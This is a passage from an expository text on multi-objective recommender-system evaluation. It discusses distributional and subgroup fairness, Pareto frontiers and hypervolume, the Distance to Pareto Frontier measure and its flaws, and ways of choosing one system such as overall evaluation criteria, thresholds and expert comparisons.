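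Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, want evaluators to examine the whole distribution of utility within each stakeholder group, and to compare subgroups such as women and men or different genres of film. When the same people have tried two systems, they also want evaluators to examine the distribution of changes in each person's utility. This can reveal harm that comparing the two systems' separate distributions would miss. If half of the listeners score 0.9 and half score 0.1, and a new system swaps their scores, the distribution stays the same even though half of the listeners are much worse off.

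They demonstrate the approach with 1,500 MovieLens users, comparing an existing recommender with a proposed replacement. Relevance is measured with rank-biased precision, which, like NDCG, gives more credit to relevant items near the top. The mean rose from 0.057 to 0.061, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The distributions added several findings:

- About 30% of users got worse recommendations. The median change was only 0.000037, so the gain in the mean came mostly from fewer than half of the users.
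- Most of the improvement went to women, who had been getting worse recommendations than men. Men did not lose on average.
- The new system spread exposure more equally among films.

When Ekstrand and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with different test data, the overall improvement was unstable, but the gap between women and men shrank consistently. They point out that a developer who looked only at the significance test might have rejected a system that helped underserved users.

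They also write that their results illustrate how a system with a higher mean can be worse for most users. The second row of the table above shows that this is possible, but it did not happen in their experiment. The system with the higher mean also had the higher median, and most users did better with it.

A difference in means can also look more or less important than it is. Ekstrand and colleagues compare two pairs of search systems. In one pair, the mean difference was only 0.003 but was statistically significant, and no query's score changed by more than about 0.04, so users would probably not notice. In the other, the mean difference was 0.06 and not significant, but scores for individual queries changed by as much as 0.6.

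### Fair between groups, unequal within them

Comparing group means still means comparing averages. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as recommenders of films, jobs and music artists. They grouped users by combinations of three characteristics, such as gender, age and occupation. They calculated the Gini index of NDCG both across the group means and across individual users.

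For one model, GLM-4-9B, the index for film recommendations was 0.130 across groups and 0.705 across individuals. For music, it was 0.162 and 0.462. On average, the groups got recommendations of similar quality, but quality varied widely among users within a group.

Part of this difference comes from how offline tests work. GLM-4-9B had a hit rate of 0.377 on films, so about 62% of users had an NDCG of 0, which alone puts the individual Gini index at 0.62 or more. Some of those users may have scored 0 only because of which films the test happened to count as relevant. Averaging over a group evens out this chance variation along with real differences in treatment.

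No individual measure consistently ranked the models in the same order as any group measure, so Rampisela and colleagues recommend evaluating both levels. Individual fairness usually means that similar people should get similar treatment. But according to *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), existing individual measures either ignore how similar users are or hardly respond to differences in the quality of their recommendations. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for both.

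The groups an evaluator chooses may also not be the ones that fare worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a search for groups of patients on whom a system for detecting enlarged hearts performed unusually. One group it found had an accuracy gap of 0.260. Among the groups defined in advance, the largest disparity was for Black patients, whose accuracy was 0.03 below average. However, accuracy differed significantly in only 8 of the 17 groups the search found, so the other results are uncertain. A recommender's users could be divided in just as many ways as these patients.

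### Noisy estimates for small groups

The main objection to reporting results by subgroup is that small groups give unreliable estimates. *RouteRec* (2026) describes a system that chooses between several recommenders for each user. The system's hit rate was 0.370 in a "long-tail" group of 18 users, compared with 0.333 for BM25, a keyword-matching method. Averaged over three runs, that difference is two-thirds of one user. In two groups of 250 users, BM25 was ahead, by 0.256 to 0.220 and by 0.256 to 0.232. The paper warns that the small groups leave "substantial uncertainty".

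The standard error of a hit rate h measured on n users is roughly

√(h(1 − h) / n)

A hit rate of 0.333 among 18 users has a standard error of 0.11, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.55. An evaluator would need about 2,100 users in that group alone to narrow the margin to 0.02 either way.

Groups shrink quickly as characteristics are combined. In the job data that Rampisela and colleagues used, 523 users formed 36 groups by degree, field of study and years of experience. The median group had seven people, and the smallest had one. GLM-4-9B had a hit rate of 0.054 on this dataset. Even if its true hit rate were the same for everyone, a group of seven would have a 68% chance of containing no hits. The Gini index across groups was 0.828, but with groups this small, much of that inequality could be due to chance.

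Checking many groups also produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even if none of the differences are real. Ekstrand and colleagues warn against fishing for results this way, and say that describing the distributions in full is safer than selecting a few examples. They also recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test users, with replacement, and checking how much the result varies. Bootstrapping doesn't help with a group of one, because every new sample from that group contains the same person.

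Merging small groups reduces the noise, but it also lets gains and losses cancel again. An evaluator also can't assume that a group is unharmed because its loss isn't statistically significant. Suppose BM25 finds something relevant for six of the 18 long-tail users, and a replacement does so for only three of those six and none of the other 12. The group's hit rate has halved, but an exact test on the same 18 people gives a p-value of 0.25.

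## Pareto frontiers and single scores built from them

The TriRec experiments showed that changing one setting can make the same recommender more accurate but less fair. Most recommenders have several settings that developers choose before training, so an algorithm has a range of possible trade-offs rather than a single score vector. A streaming service that has not yet decided how much relevance to give up for provider fairness may want to compare these ranges before choosing weights.

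Pareto dominance lets an evaluator compare algorithms without weighting the scores. The evaluator trains each algorithm with many combinations of settings, computes a score vector for each version, and discards every version that another version of the same algorithm dominates. The remaining versions form that algorithm's Pareto frontier. If every point on one algorithm's frontier is dominated by some point on another's, the second algorithm is the better choice. More often the frontiers cross, with one algorithm offering better trade-offs at high relevance and the other at high fairness. In that case, researchers describe each frontier with numbers called quality indicators.

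### Five algorithms with 32 settings each

In *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics* (2024), Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues trained five algorithms with 32 combinations of settings each on three datasets: Amazon Music, Goodreads (books) and MovieLens1M (films). For each algorithm, they built one frontier from NDCG, novelty and diversity, and another from NDCG and popularity bias. Their bias metric is higher when less popular items get more places in users' lists, so it is the closest of their metrics to provider fairness.

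They report four indicators for each frontier:

- **Share on the frontier:** the proportion of the 32 versions that no other version dominates. (They call this the "error ratio", although a higher value is better.)
- **Maximum spread:** how far the frontier extends on each dimension.
- **Spacing:** how much the distances between points on the frontier vary.
- **Hypervolume:** the size of the region that the frontier dominates. With two dimensions, this is an area.

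The table gives their hypervolumes for NDCG and popularity bias, where larger is better.

| Algorithm | Amazon Music | Goodreads | MovieLens1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE-R | 0.0136 | 0.0044 | 0.0028 |
| UserKNN | 0.0145 | 0.0227 | 0.0819 |
| LightGCN | 0.0084 | 0.0070 | 0.0097 |
| MultiVAE | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0164 |
| RP3β | 0.0349 | 0.0554 | 0.1401 |

Paparella and colleagues name EASE-R and UserKNN as the most accurate algorithms. But EASE-R had the smallest hypervolume on Goodreads and MovieLens1M, while RP3β had the largest on all three datasets. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could have dismissed RP3β, even though it offered the widest choice of trade-offs between accuracy and bias. An accurate algorithm can also offer a wide choice, since UserKNN had the second-largest hypervolume on every dataset.

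The other indicators help to explain the result. On MovieLens1M, 21 of EASE-R's 32 versions were on its frontier, more than for any other algorithm, but they were close together, with a maximum spread of 0.06. A developer could therefore change EASE-R's settings many times and still get roughly the same balance. RP3β had 15 versions on its frontier and a maximum spread of 0.87. Spacing is hard to interpret alone because it measures how much the distances between points vary, and a frontier with only two points has a single distance, so its spacing is 0.

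The winner also depends on which criteria are included. With accuracy, novelty and diversity, EASE-R had the largest hypervolume on Amazon Music, and UserKNN had the largest on the other two datasets. RP3β came fourth on Amazon Music, and second and fourth on the other two.

Trying more settings can raise an algorithm's hypervolume but never lower it, so it was important that Paparella and colleagues gave all five algorithms the same number. Even then, 32 settings may cover one algorithm's possibilities better than another's. A frontier also keeps only the best results, so if the scores are noisy, it tends to keep results that look good by chance.

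### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is an aggregate score, even though it needs no explicit weights. To compute it for two dimensions, an evaluator chooses a reference point that is worse than every version being compared and draws a rectangle from that point to each point on the frontier. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

If a frontier has only one point and the reference point is (0, 0), the hypervolume is the product of the two scores. It then ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, so a gain on one dimension can offset a loss on the other. Multiplying all the scores on one dimension by a constant doesn't change the ranking if the evaluator rescales the reference point too. This is an advantage over a weighted sum. But moving the reference point can reverse the ranking.

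Suppose algorithm L has two versions, which score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and algorithm M has one that scores (0.6, 0.6). None of the three versions dominates another.

| Reference point | Hypervolume of L | Hypervolume of M |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.16 |

All three reference points are worse than every version, yet L wins with the first two and M wins with the last. Versions with one weak score get less credit when the reference point is higher. Paparella and colleagues do not state their reference point, so readers can't check whether another choice would have changed the order. A small change would probably not remove RP3β's lead on MovieLens1M, where its hypervolume is 50 times EASE-R's, but it might remove UserKNN's lead over EASE-R on Amazon Music, which is 0.0145 to 0.0136.

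Hypervolume also rewards a range of options, but a company usually deploys one version at a time. If the streaming service needs scores of at least 0.5 on both dimensions, only M qualifies, even though L has the larger area at (0, 0).

### More dimensions leave more systems undominated

Comparisons based on dominance become less decisive as an evaluator adds dimensions. A new dimension can add systems to the frontier, because a system that was worse on every earlier dimension may be better on the new one. It can remove a system only if another system had exactly the same scores on all the earlier dimensions.

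To see how quickly this happens, suppose 32 systems have scores that are independent across dimensions, with no ties. Rank the systems by their first score. With two dimensions, the system in place i is undominated only if its second score is higher than those of all the systems above it. The probability of that is 1/i, so the expected number of undominated systems is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/32 = 4.1

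Repeating the argument for more dimensions gives these averages:

| Dimensions | Undominated systems, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 20.2 |
| 9 | 30.5 |

EvalRS had nine scores. If they had been independent, dominance would have eliminated only one or two of 32 entries.

The size of a Pareto frontier depends on how many dimensions there are and how much they conflict. Real scores are rarely independent, and when they rise and fall together, fewer systems are undominated. In the experiments by Paparella and colleagues, 162 of the 480 versions (34%) were on their algorithm's frontier for accuracy and bias, but only 125 (26%) were on the one for accuracy, novelty and diversity, despite the extra dimension. This is probably because accuracy and novelty conflicted less than accuracy and bias.

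### Joint measures

A joint measure combines fairness and relevance in one formula, so there are no separate scores to compare. Rampisela describes two approaches. Some joint measures compare each item's exposure with its relevance, on the principle that more relevant items should get more exposure. Others combine exposure and relevance, for example by multiplying them, to estimate how often users will interact with each item, and then measure how unequally these interactions are distributed across items.

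Inequity of amortised attention (IAA) takes the first approach. For m users and n items, it is the average gap between exposure and relevance:

IAA = (1 / mn) Σu Σi |exposure of i to u − relevance of i to u|

Relevance and exposure both run from 0 to 1, exposure falls steadily from the top of the list to the bottom, and a lower IAA is better. For example, a listener would enjoy only P and Q out of the songs P, Q, R and S, and the three places in the list have exposures of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The order S, P, Q gives gaps between relevance and exposure of 1 for S, 1/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 0 for R, so IAA, the average gap, is 0.5. The order P, R, S also gives 0.5, although it leaves out Q, which the listener would enjoy. The best possible order, P, Q, S, gives 0.167, so even a perfect recommender would not reach 0 in this example.

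Rampisela and colleagues computed IAA and four other joint measures for 16 systems on each of six datasets. The systems were four recommendation algorithms, each with its original lists and with three kinds of re-ranking for fairness. The datasets covered music, beauty products, videos, jokes and, twice, films. The other joint measures were:

- **II-F and AI-F**, from the exposure-fairness family in the previous section, with relevance setting the target exposure.
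- **Item better-off**, the share of items whose estimated benefit is at least 10% higher than it would be if the system recommended items at random.
- **Mean max envy**, the most that an item could gain by swapping its exposure with another item's, averaged over all items.

The five joint measures never all ranked the same system first. IAA and II-F always had the same top system, which was also the best by relevance on four of the six datasets. Mean max envy and AI-F had the same top system on five datasets, and it sometimes matched that of the pure fairness metrics. Item better-off had a different top system from the other four measures on four datasets. Overall, the top system under a joint measure was also the top system under a relevance or fairness metric 73.3% of the time. A single joint score may therefore reflect mainly relevance or mainly fairness, and an evaluator can't tell which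 from the score alone.

The scores also fell within narrow ranges. On Lastfm, all 16 systems had an IAA of 0.004 to three decimal places, while their NDCG ranged from 0.102 to 0.261. All 16 also had the same IAA on the beauty products (0.011), the videos (0.001) and the larger film dataset (0.007). The ranges are narrow because the gap in the formula is zero for any item that is neither recommended nor relevant. Lastfm has 2,823 items, but each user gets ten recommendations and has about eight relevant items in the test data, so IAA could not exceed about 0.006 even if every recommendation were wrong.

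More decimal places would separate the systems, but readers would still struggle to judge whether a difference of 0.0001 was large. Rampisela lists a compressed range among the practical weaknesses of fairness measures, because it makes fairer recommendations hard to distinguish from less fair ones.

### How Distance to Pareto Frontier works

*Beyond Accuracy* (Paparella, 2025) lists choosing a single solution from a set of trade-offs among the open challenges for recommender systems. One common answer is to choose the option closest to an ideal point. *HiMARS* (Lotfian and Kabgani, 2026) does this to select a recommendation list that is both accurate and diverse. Its ideal point combines the best accuracy and the best diversity found anywhere on the frontier, though usually no single list achieves both. For algorithm L, the ideal point would be (0.9, 0.9), which is far from both versions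 of L.

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, proposed measuring the distance to a point that some set of lists can actually reach. Their method, Distance to Pareto Frontier (DPFR), has five steps:

1. **Build the most relevant lists possible.** The evaluator uses the withheld test data as an answer key and recommends ten relevant items to each user. If a user has more than ten, the evaluator chooses those with the least exposure so far. If a user has fewer, the least exposed items in the catalogue fill the remaining places.
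2. **Make the lists fairer one replacement at a time.** The evaluator takes the most frequently recommended item and replaces it in one user's list with an item that nobody has received yet. Once every item has appeared, the least recommended one takes its place instead. Users who would find the new item relevant come first, followed by those who have the old item near the bottom of their list.
3. **Record the frontier.** The evaluator computes relevance and fairness after each replacement and stops when no item appears more than km/n times, rounded up, where k is the length of each list. The undominated pairs of scores form the frontier.
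4. **Choose a reference point.** The evaluator moves along the frontier from its most relevant end, covers a fraction α of its total length, and takes the nearest point.
5. **Measure the distance.** For a reference point (r\*, f\*) and a system with relevance r and fairness f,

DPFR = √((r\* − r)² + (f\* − f)²)

The system with the smallest distance ranks first.

Suppose a frontier has four (relevance, fairness) points: (0.90, 0.45), (0.70, 0.70), (0.60, 0.90) and (0.55, 1.00). The distances between neighbouring points are 0.320, 0.224 and 0.112, for a total length of 0.656. With α = 0.5, the evaluator moves 0.328 along the frontier, and the nearest point is (0.70, 0.70). A system that scores (0.40, 0.30) is 0.30 below this point on relevance and 0.40 below on fairness, so its DPFR is 0.50.

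DPFR's frontier comes from the test data, so its scores, unlike min-max scaled scores, don't depend on which other systems the evaluator includes. Adding a weak competitor therefore cannot change the order of two existing systems.

The algorithm approximates the frontier because checking every possible set of lists would take far too long. Rampisela and colleagues compared its results with exhaustive searches on 100 tiny samples from each dataset, with two to five users and four or five items. At least 93% of the frontiers matched exactly, but the same check is infeasible on a full dataset. Computing the frontier took 14 hours on the joke dataset, which has about 62,000 test users, and 76 minutes or less on the others. Computing only six points spread along the frontier gave nearly the same rankings.

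Reaching a point on this frontier requires knowing in advance which items each user will choose. Real recommenders have to predict those choices, so much of their distance from the frontier comes from prediction errors. On Lastfm, the published distances for NDCG and entropy imply a reference point with an NDCG of about 0.89 and an entropy of about 0.99. The highest NDCG among the 16 systems was 0.261. The distance therefore doesn't measure how much fairness a company could gain with its existing ability to predict what people like.

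### What α does

The two DPFR papers interpret α differently. The 2025 paper says that only relevance counts when α = 0 and only fairness counts when α = 1. In the 2026 paper, these values give relevance or fairness the highest priority, but both still count. The formula supports the later interpretation. Changing α moves the reference point, but the distance still includes the gaps in both relevance and fairness, so a system's fairness affects its DPFR even at α = 0.

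Nor does α = 0.5 give relevance and fairness equal weight in the sense of a weighted sum. It selects the halfway point along the frontier. The amount of fairness that offsets a small loss of relevance, per unit lost, is

(r\* − r) / (f\* − f)

as long as the system is below the reference point on both dimensions. This exchange rate differs from system to system, because a change counts for more on whichever dimension has the larger gap. One of the Lastfm systems, MultiVAE + GS, scored 0.235 on NDCG and 0.740 on entropy. Its gaps were about 0.66 and 0.25, so a unit of relevance was worth roughly 2.7 units of fairness. In a plain average, it is worth one.

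Rampisela and colleagues suggest choosing a balanced α by trying many values and finding one at which the DPFR ranking agrees equally well with the relevance ranking and the fairness ranking. Instead of choosing α, an evaluator can set a requirement, such as an NDCG of at least 0.8, and use the fairest point on the frontier that meets it. Such a requirement is easier to explain to a stakeholder than a fraction of a curve's length.

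### Disagreement with the plain average

In the 2026 study, no system was best on both relevance and fairness on any of the six datasets. Rampisela and colleagues then compared the winner by DPFR, with α = 0.5, with the winner by the plain average of the two scores. They did this on each dataset for 12 metric pairs, which combined four relevance metrics with three fairness metrics, for a total of 72 comparisons.

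They repeated this with 11 artificial systems per dataset. The first recommended as many relevant items as possible to everyone. Each later system gave only irrelevant items to another 10% of users, until nobody received anything relevant. The table shows how many of the 12 metric pairs led to different winners.

| Dataset | 16 trained systems | 11 artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lastfm (music) | 7 | 12 |
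| Amazon Luxury Beauty | 0 | 12 |
| QK-video | 1 | 2 |
| Jester (jokes) | 6 | 4 |
| MovieLens 10M | 4 | 11 |
| MovieLens 20M | 3 | 12 |
| Total, out of 72 | 21 (29.17%) | 53 (73.61%) |

The 72 comparisons are not independent, because each dataset uses the same systems for all 12 pairs. The higher percentage comes from systems that range from perfect relevance to none, a much wider range than the trained systems cover.

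Two examples from Lastfm illustrate a possible disagreement. "BC" marks lists that a re-ranker reordered by combining each item's rank for predicted relevance with its rank for low exposure.

| System | Relevance metric | Relevance | Entropy | Average | DPFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCL + GS | NDCG | 0.252 | 0.705 | 0.479 | 0.700 |
| MultiVAE + GS | NDCG | 0.235 | 0.740 | 0.488 | 0.702 |
| MultiVAE | Recall | 0.224 | 0.707 | 0.466 | 0.656 |
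| MultiVAE + BC | Recall | 0.163 | 0.820 | 0.492 | 0.675 |

With NDCG, NCL + GS scored best on DPFR and MultiVAE + GS scored best on the average. Their DPFR scores differ by only 0.002, so the disagreement matters little in practice. With recall, the original MultiVAE scored best on DPFR, while the average favored a version with 27% lower recall and more evenly distributed exposure. A service that cared mainly about listeners would probably prefer the original, and one that wanted to help little-known artists might prefer the other version.

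DPFR's ranking depends on the fairness metric. On Lastfm, with NDCG as the relevance metric, NCL + BC ranked first when the Jain index measured how evenly the system distributed exposure, NCL + GS ranked first with entropy, and MultiVAE + GS ranked first with the Gini index. Each led by no more than 0.002.

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that the average is unreliable, partly because it follows whichever score varies more. But their percentages only measure how often the average disagrees with their own method. The study can't show how often the average is wrong because it has no outside standard for the right choice, such as the judgements of listeners and artists who compared the systems.

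The two methods can also agree on a doubtful choice. On QK-video, with NDCG and entropy, both ranked ItemKNN + BC above NCL. ItemKNN + BC distributed exposure almost perfectly evenly, with an entropy of 0.979 against 0.507 for NCL. But it gave only 4.6% of users a relevant recommendation, compared with 13.0% for NCL. All 16 systems had an NDCG below 0.04, so the differences in relevance were tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and fairness determined both rankings.

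Rampisela and colleagues offer other evidence for DPFR. When they varied the weight on fairness, DPFR's rankings changed more gradually than those of a weighted average. They also compared both methods with two simple counts, the number of relevant recommendations and the number of different items recommended. The weighted average tended to correlate more strongly with these counts, which they interpret as a sign that it leans towards one side. But a weak correlation is only limited evidence of balance, because a random ranking would barely correlate with either count.

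### When the better system is farther away

DPFR can rank a dominated system above the system that dominates it. A constructed example uses the four-point frontier above and α = 0.5, which puts the reference point at (0.70, 0.70).

| System | Relevance | Fairness | Distance from (0.70, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.224 |
| U | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 |

T has the same relevance as U and is fairer, so T dominates U. T is also on the frontier, but U ranks higher because it is closer to the reference point. The formula squares each gap, so being 0.20 above the reference point on fairness increases the distance as much as being 0.20 below it.

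The case is consistent with the published definition. The reference point is on the frontier, so no system can dominate it, but a system can exceed it on one dimension by scoring lower on the other. The definition ranks systems by distance alone, without a check for dominance first.

The problem becomes more likely when α is close to 0 or 1. At α = 0, the reference point in this example is the most relevant point on the frontier, (0.90, 0.45), which is also the least fair. A system at (0.70, 0.45) is 0.20 from that point, while one at (0.70, 0.70) is 0.32 away, although it is just as relevant and much fairer. An evaluator who gives relevance the highest priority would therefore penalise extra fairness that did not reduce relevance.

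Counting only shortfalls would prevent these reversals:

√(max(0, r\* − r)² + max(0, f\* − f)²)

T and U would then tie at 0.10, and the evaluator could break the tie in favour of the dominating system. If no system exceeds the reference point on either dimension, this version gives the same results as the original, and neither can rank a dominating system below the one it dominates.

The same condition matters for an argument about Manhattan distance, which adds the two gaps instead of squaring them. Rampisela and colleagues argue that it would rank systems exactly as the plain average does:

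|r\* − r| + |f\* − f| = (r\* + f\*) − (r + f)

Since r\* + f\* is the same for every system, the system with the smallest distance has the highest total, and therefore the highest average. The equation holds only if r is no greater than r\* and f is no greater than f\*. Rampisela and colleagues justify this condition by saying that the reference point is an ideal trade-off, so its scores should always be at least as high as a system's. But being on the frontier guarantees only that no system dominates the reference point, so a system can still exceed it on one score. In the constructed case, T has the higher average (0.75 against 0.65) but also the greater Manhattan distance (0.30 against 0.10), so average and distance rank the two systems in opposite orders.

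The assumption causes no visible problems for the 16 trained systems. Rampisela and colleagues found that Manhattan distance and the average ranked them identically on every dataset and metric pair. On Lastfm, for example, the systems were far below the reference NDCG of about 0.89, and their highest entropy was 0.826, compared with a reference value of about 0.99.

The first artificial system on Lastfm has the maximum NDCG of 1, about 0.11 above the reference point, and DPFR penalizes it for the excess. Rampisela and colleagues report that the average tended to agree with the relevance metrics in this test. Wherever the average favored the first artificial system and DPFR did not, the system DPFR favored gave at least a tenth of users nothing relevant. That system may have distributed exposure more evenly, but some of its advantage could have come from the penalty on the artificial system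 for exceeding the reference point. The published totals don't show how many of the 53 disagreements arose this way.

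## Choosing one system from several scores

Systems A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, so their scores alone don't show which one the streaming service should launch. Whoever chooses between them puts a value on provider fairness, even if nobody writes that value down.

### The case for a single score

With a single score, evaluators set this value in advance, as weights that other people can check. The EvalRS 2022 contest is a good example, despite its faults. Because the organisers had published their scoring procedure, Park and colleagues could recalculate the weights and see how little hit rate counted. An informal panel could have had the same bias without anyone being able to measure it.

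Developers also need an objective when they tune a system. Five algorithms with 32 combinations of settings each give 160 versions, or 12,720 pairs to compare, and a committee can't judge every version when a program tries thousands of settings. The program could search for the whole Pareto frontier instead, but someone would still have to choose one version from it.

The same problem arises in online experiments, or A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to the current system or a changed one and compares the results. Microsoft's search engine Bing runs more than 10,000 of these a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on such experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020). That is about 27 a day, which is too many to debate priorities anew for each one.

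Companies usually choose between systems using an overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define it as a single metric that incorporates the trade-offs among revenue, cost, customer satisfaction, loyalty and other goals. They consider it essential because experiments very often improve one of these and worsen another. They recommend computing hundreds of metrics, which can reveal surprises, but basing decisions on the OEC.

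A good overall evaluation criterion (OEC) has to respond within about two weeks and also predict long-term success. Short-term profit is a poor choice because raising prices can increase it for a while and then drive customers away. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug that gave Bing's users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer sessions per user, which shows whether people come back. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (2020), a later chapter of the textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that finding a good OEC often takes several attempts.

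In practice, an OEC may be a goal plus a constraint rather than the single number its definition suggests. In one Bing experiment, Kohavi and Longbotham give the OEC as higher revenue per user without harm to key engagement metrics. The experiment added extra links to ads. Revenue rose, but engagement fell and pages loaded more slowly. When the team made room for the links by showing fewer ads, the change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users. A weighted sum could have approved the first version if it gave revenue enough weight.

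An OEC also covers only the interests that someone has included. For a search engine, Kohavi, Tang and Xu suggest combining usage, relevance and advertising revenue, which concern users and the company but not the websites that depend on the rankings. They accept that a large organisation may need several OECs. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), who work at Spotify, add in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that developing an OEC takes long research and strong agreement within the company, and that a complicated formula makes results hard for experimenters to understand.

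Openness and speed are reasons to use an explicit rule. A weighted sum is only one kind, and Burke and colleagues describe several others. People can specify a rule directly by choosing weights or turning some metrics into constraints. Evaluators can also infer a rule from data, either by measuring distance to a Pareto frontier, as DPFR does, or by learning from experts' judgements.

### Minimum thresholds

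An evaluator can eliminate every system that scores below a set minimum and then rank the rest. For example, the streaming service could set a minimum for provider fairness and launch the system with the highest relevance among those that meet it.

| Minimum provider fairness | Systems that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | A, B, C | A |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.60 | B, C | B |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.65 | B | B |
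| Above 0.65 | None | None |

Every minimum between 0.21 and 0.65 leads to B, so people who disagree about the exact figure can still agree on the system. Thresholds can also select balanced systems that no weighted sum would choose. For example, a minimum of 0.4 on both dimensions would select F, which scored 0.45 on each, over D and E, which each scored 0 on one.

Thresholds are compatible with Pareto dominance, because any system that dominates a qualifying one also qualifies. If the evaluator then ranks the qualifying systems by a weighted sum with positive weights, a dominated system can't rank first. If the evaluator ranks them by relevance alone, a dominated system could tie with the one that dominates it and be chosen.

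Lonkar recommends thresholds as a guard against compensatory masking, but a threshold also determines how much one score counts against another. A system that falls below the minimum is rejected, however well it does on the other scores. If relevance then decides among the systems that pass, any fairness above the minimum is ignored. With a minimum of 0.50, a system that scored 0.95 on relevance, 0.49 on provider fairness and 0.95 on revenue would fail by 0.01, although it is far better than B for listeners and the platform. Another that scored 0.66, 0.50 and 0.65 would beat B by 0.01 on relevance, although it is 0.15 less fair. Developers who know the rule have little reason to aim much above the minimum, as the EvalRS teams showed with hit rate.

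Ranking the qualifying systems by a weighted sum would give credit for extra fairness, but it would also allow compensation again above the line.

Choosing the minimum is itself a trade-off. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 replaces A with B, which lowers relevance by 0.25 and revenue by 0.20. People who set the minimum without knowing the candidates can't see this loss, but if they have already seen the scores, they can choose a minimum that produces the winner they want. Lonkar recommends fixing the limits before looking at the test results and not relaxing them afterwards. If the service had also required a relevance of at least 0.70, neither A nor B would qualify, and under Lonkar's rules the service would have to keep working on them.

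Noise matters most near the line. A system whose true score is exactly at the minimum will pass about half the time if the evaluator looks only at the measured score. Lonkar therefore requires the upper confidence bound on an error rate to be below the limit. If n independent cases contain no errors, the bound is

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Suppose the service wants no more than 1% of children's playlists to contain unsuitable songs. A test of 100 playlists without a single failure gives a bound of 3.0%, which isn't enough to pass. The service would need 299 clean playlists, or 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

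Adding a soft limit can lessen the effect of a hard one. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a job recommender with both kinds of fairness limit. If a result crosses a hard limit, the system has to try other settings before it can show any recommendations. It logs smaller deviations so that a gradual decline becomes visible. Forster and colleagues have not tested the design, and they warn that limits that are too strict could leave some job seekers without recommendations.

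### A relevance cutoff that maximises profit

Burke and colleagues illustrate constraints with a simulation from Jannach and Adomavicius's *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017). The simulation gave each film in a ratings dataset a random profit between $0 and $4, with an average of $2. For each user, the recommender moved the most profitable films into the top ten, as long as their predicted ratings were above a cutoff.

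At first, Jannach and Adomavicius assumed that everyone buys one of the ten films. Lowering the cutoff to about 4.5 raised the average profit per user from about $2 to $3 with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering it to 4 raised profit by more than 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

They then made purchases less likely for films with lower predicted ratings. The average profit was $1.30 without re-ranking and highest with a cutoff of about 4.5. Abdollahpouri and colleagues explain that a higher cutoff left too few profitable films for the recommender to move up. With a lower cutoff, people bought nothing so often that the larger profit per sale didn't make up for the lost sales.

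The cutoff is the value that maximised profit in the simulation, so it does not guarantee consumers good recommendations. Low relevance counts against a film only because it loses sales. If users had no other shop to go to and bought something anyway, as in the first version, the most profitable cutoff would be lower and the recommendations would be worse. A cutoff meant to protect consumers has to be based on what they find acceptable. Burke and colleagues also point out that poor recommendations may drive people away in the long run, an effect the simulation leaves out. The profits and buying behaviour are invented, so the figure of 4.5 is not a guide for real shops.

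### Strict priority order

An evaluator can also rank the dimensions by importance, compare systems on the most important one, and use the next only to break ties. A wins if relevance or revenue comes first. If provider fairness comes first, B wins and C beats A.

One rule is to compare systems on the highest-priority score and use the lower-priority scores only to break ties. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but if fairness ranks above relevance, a lead of 0.001 in fairness outweighs any loss of relevance. Since exact ties are rare with measured scores, the lower priorities would hardly ever affect the choice.

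Treating small differences as ties can lead to contradictions. Suppose provider fairness comes first and the evaluator ignores differences of less than 0.05.

| System | Provider fairness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| V2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| V3 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The fairness scores of V1 and V2 differ by only 0.04, so the choice between them depends on relevance, and V1 wins. V2 beats V3 for the same reason. But V3 beats V1 because it is 0.08 fairer, so the rule doesn't produce an overall winner.

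The evaluator could instead shortlist every system within 0.05 of the fairest system's fairness score and choose the most relevant. V2 and V3 make the shortlist, and V2 wins. But if the service withdraws V3, V1 also makes the shortlist and wins. As with min-max scaling, removing a losing system can change the winner.

### Learning from expert comparisons

People who find it hard to name a weight may still be able to say which of two systems they prefer. Burke and colleagues suggest showing experts pairs of score vectors, letting them pick one or call the pair equal, and training a model to predict their judgements.

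Suppose the model is a weighted sum in which relevance and revenue have the same weight. If an expert prefers B to A, provider fairness must have a weight of more than 0.333. If the evaluator then raises A's fairness to 0.40 and the expert prefers this version to B, the weight must also be below 0.474. These two answers narrow the weight to between 0.333 and 0.474. Asking the expert to compare B and C would not have narrowed the range, since B beats C with any positive weights.

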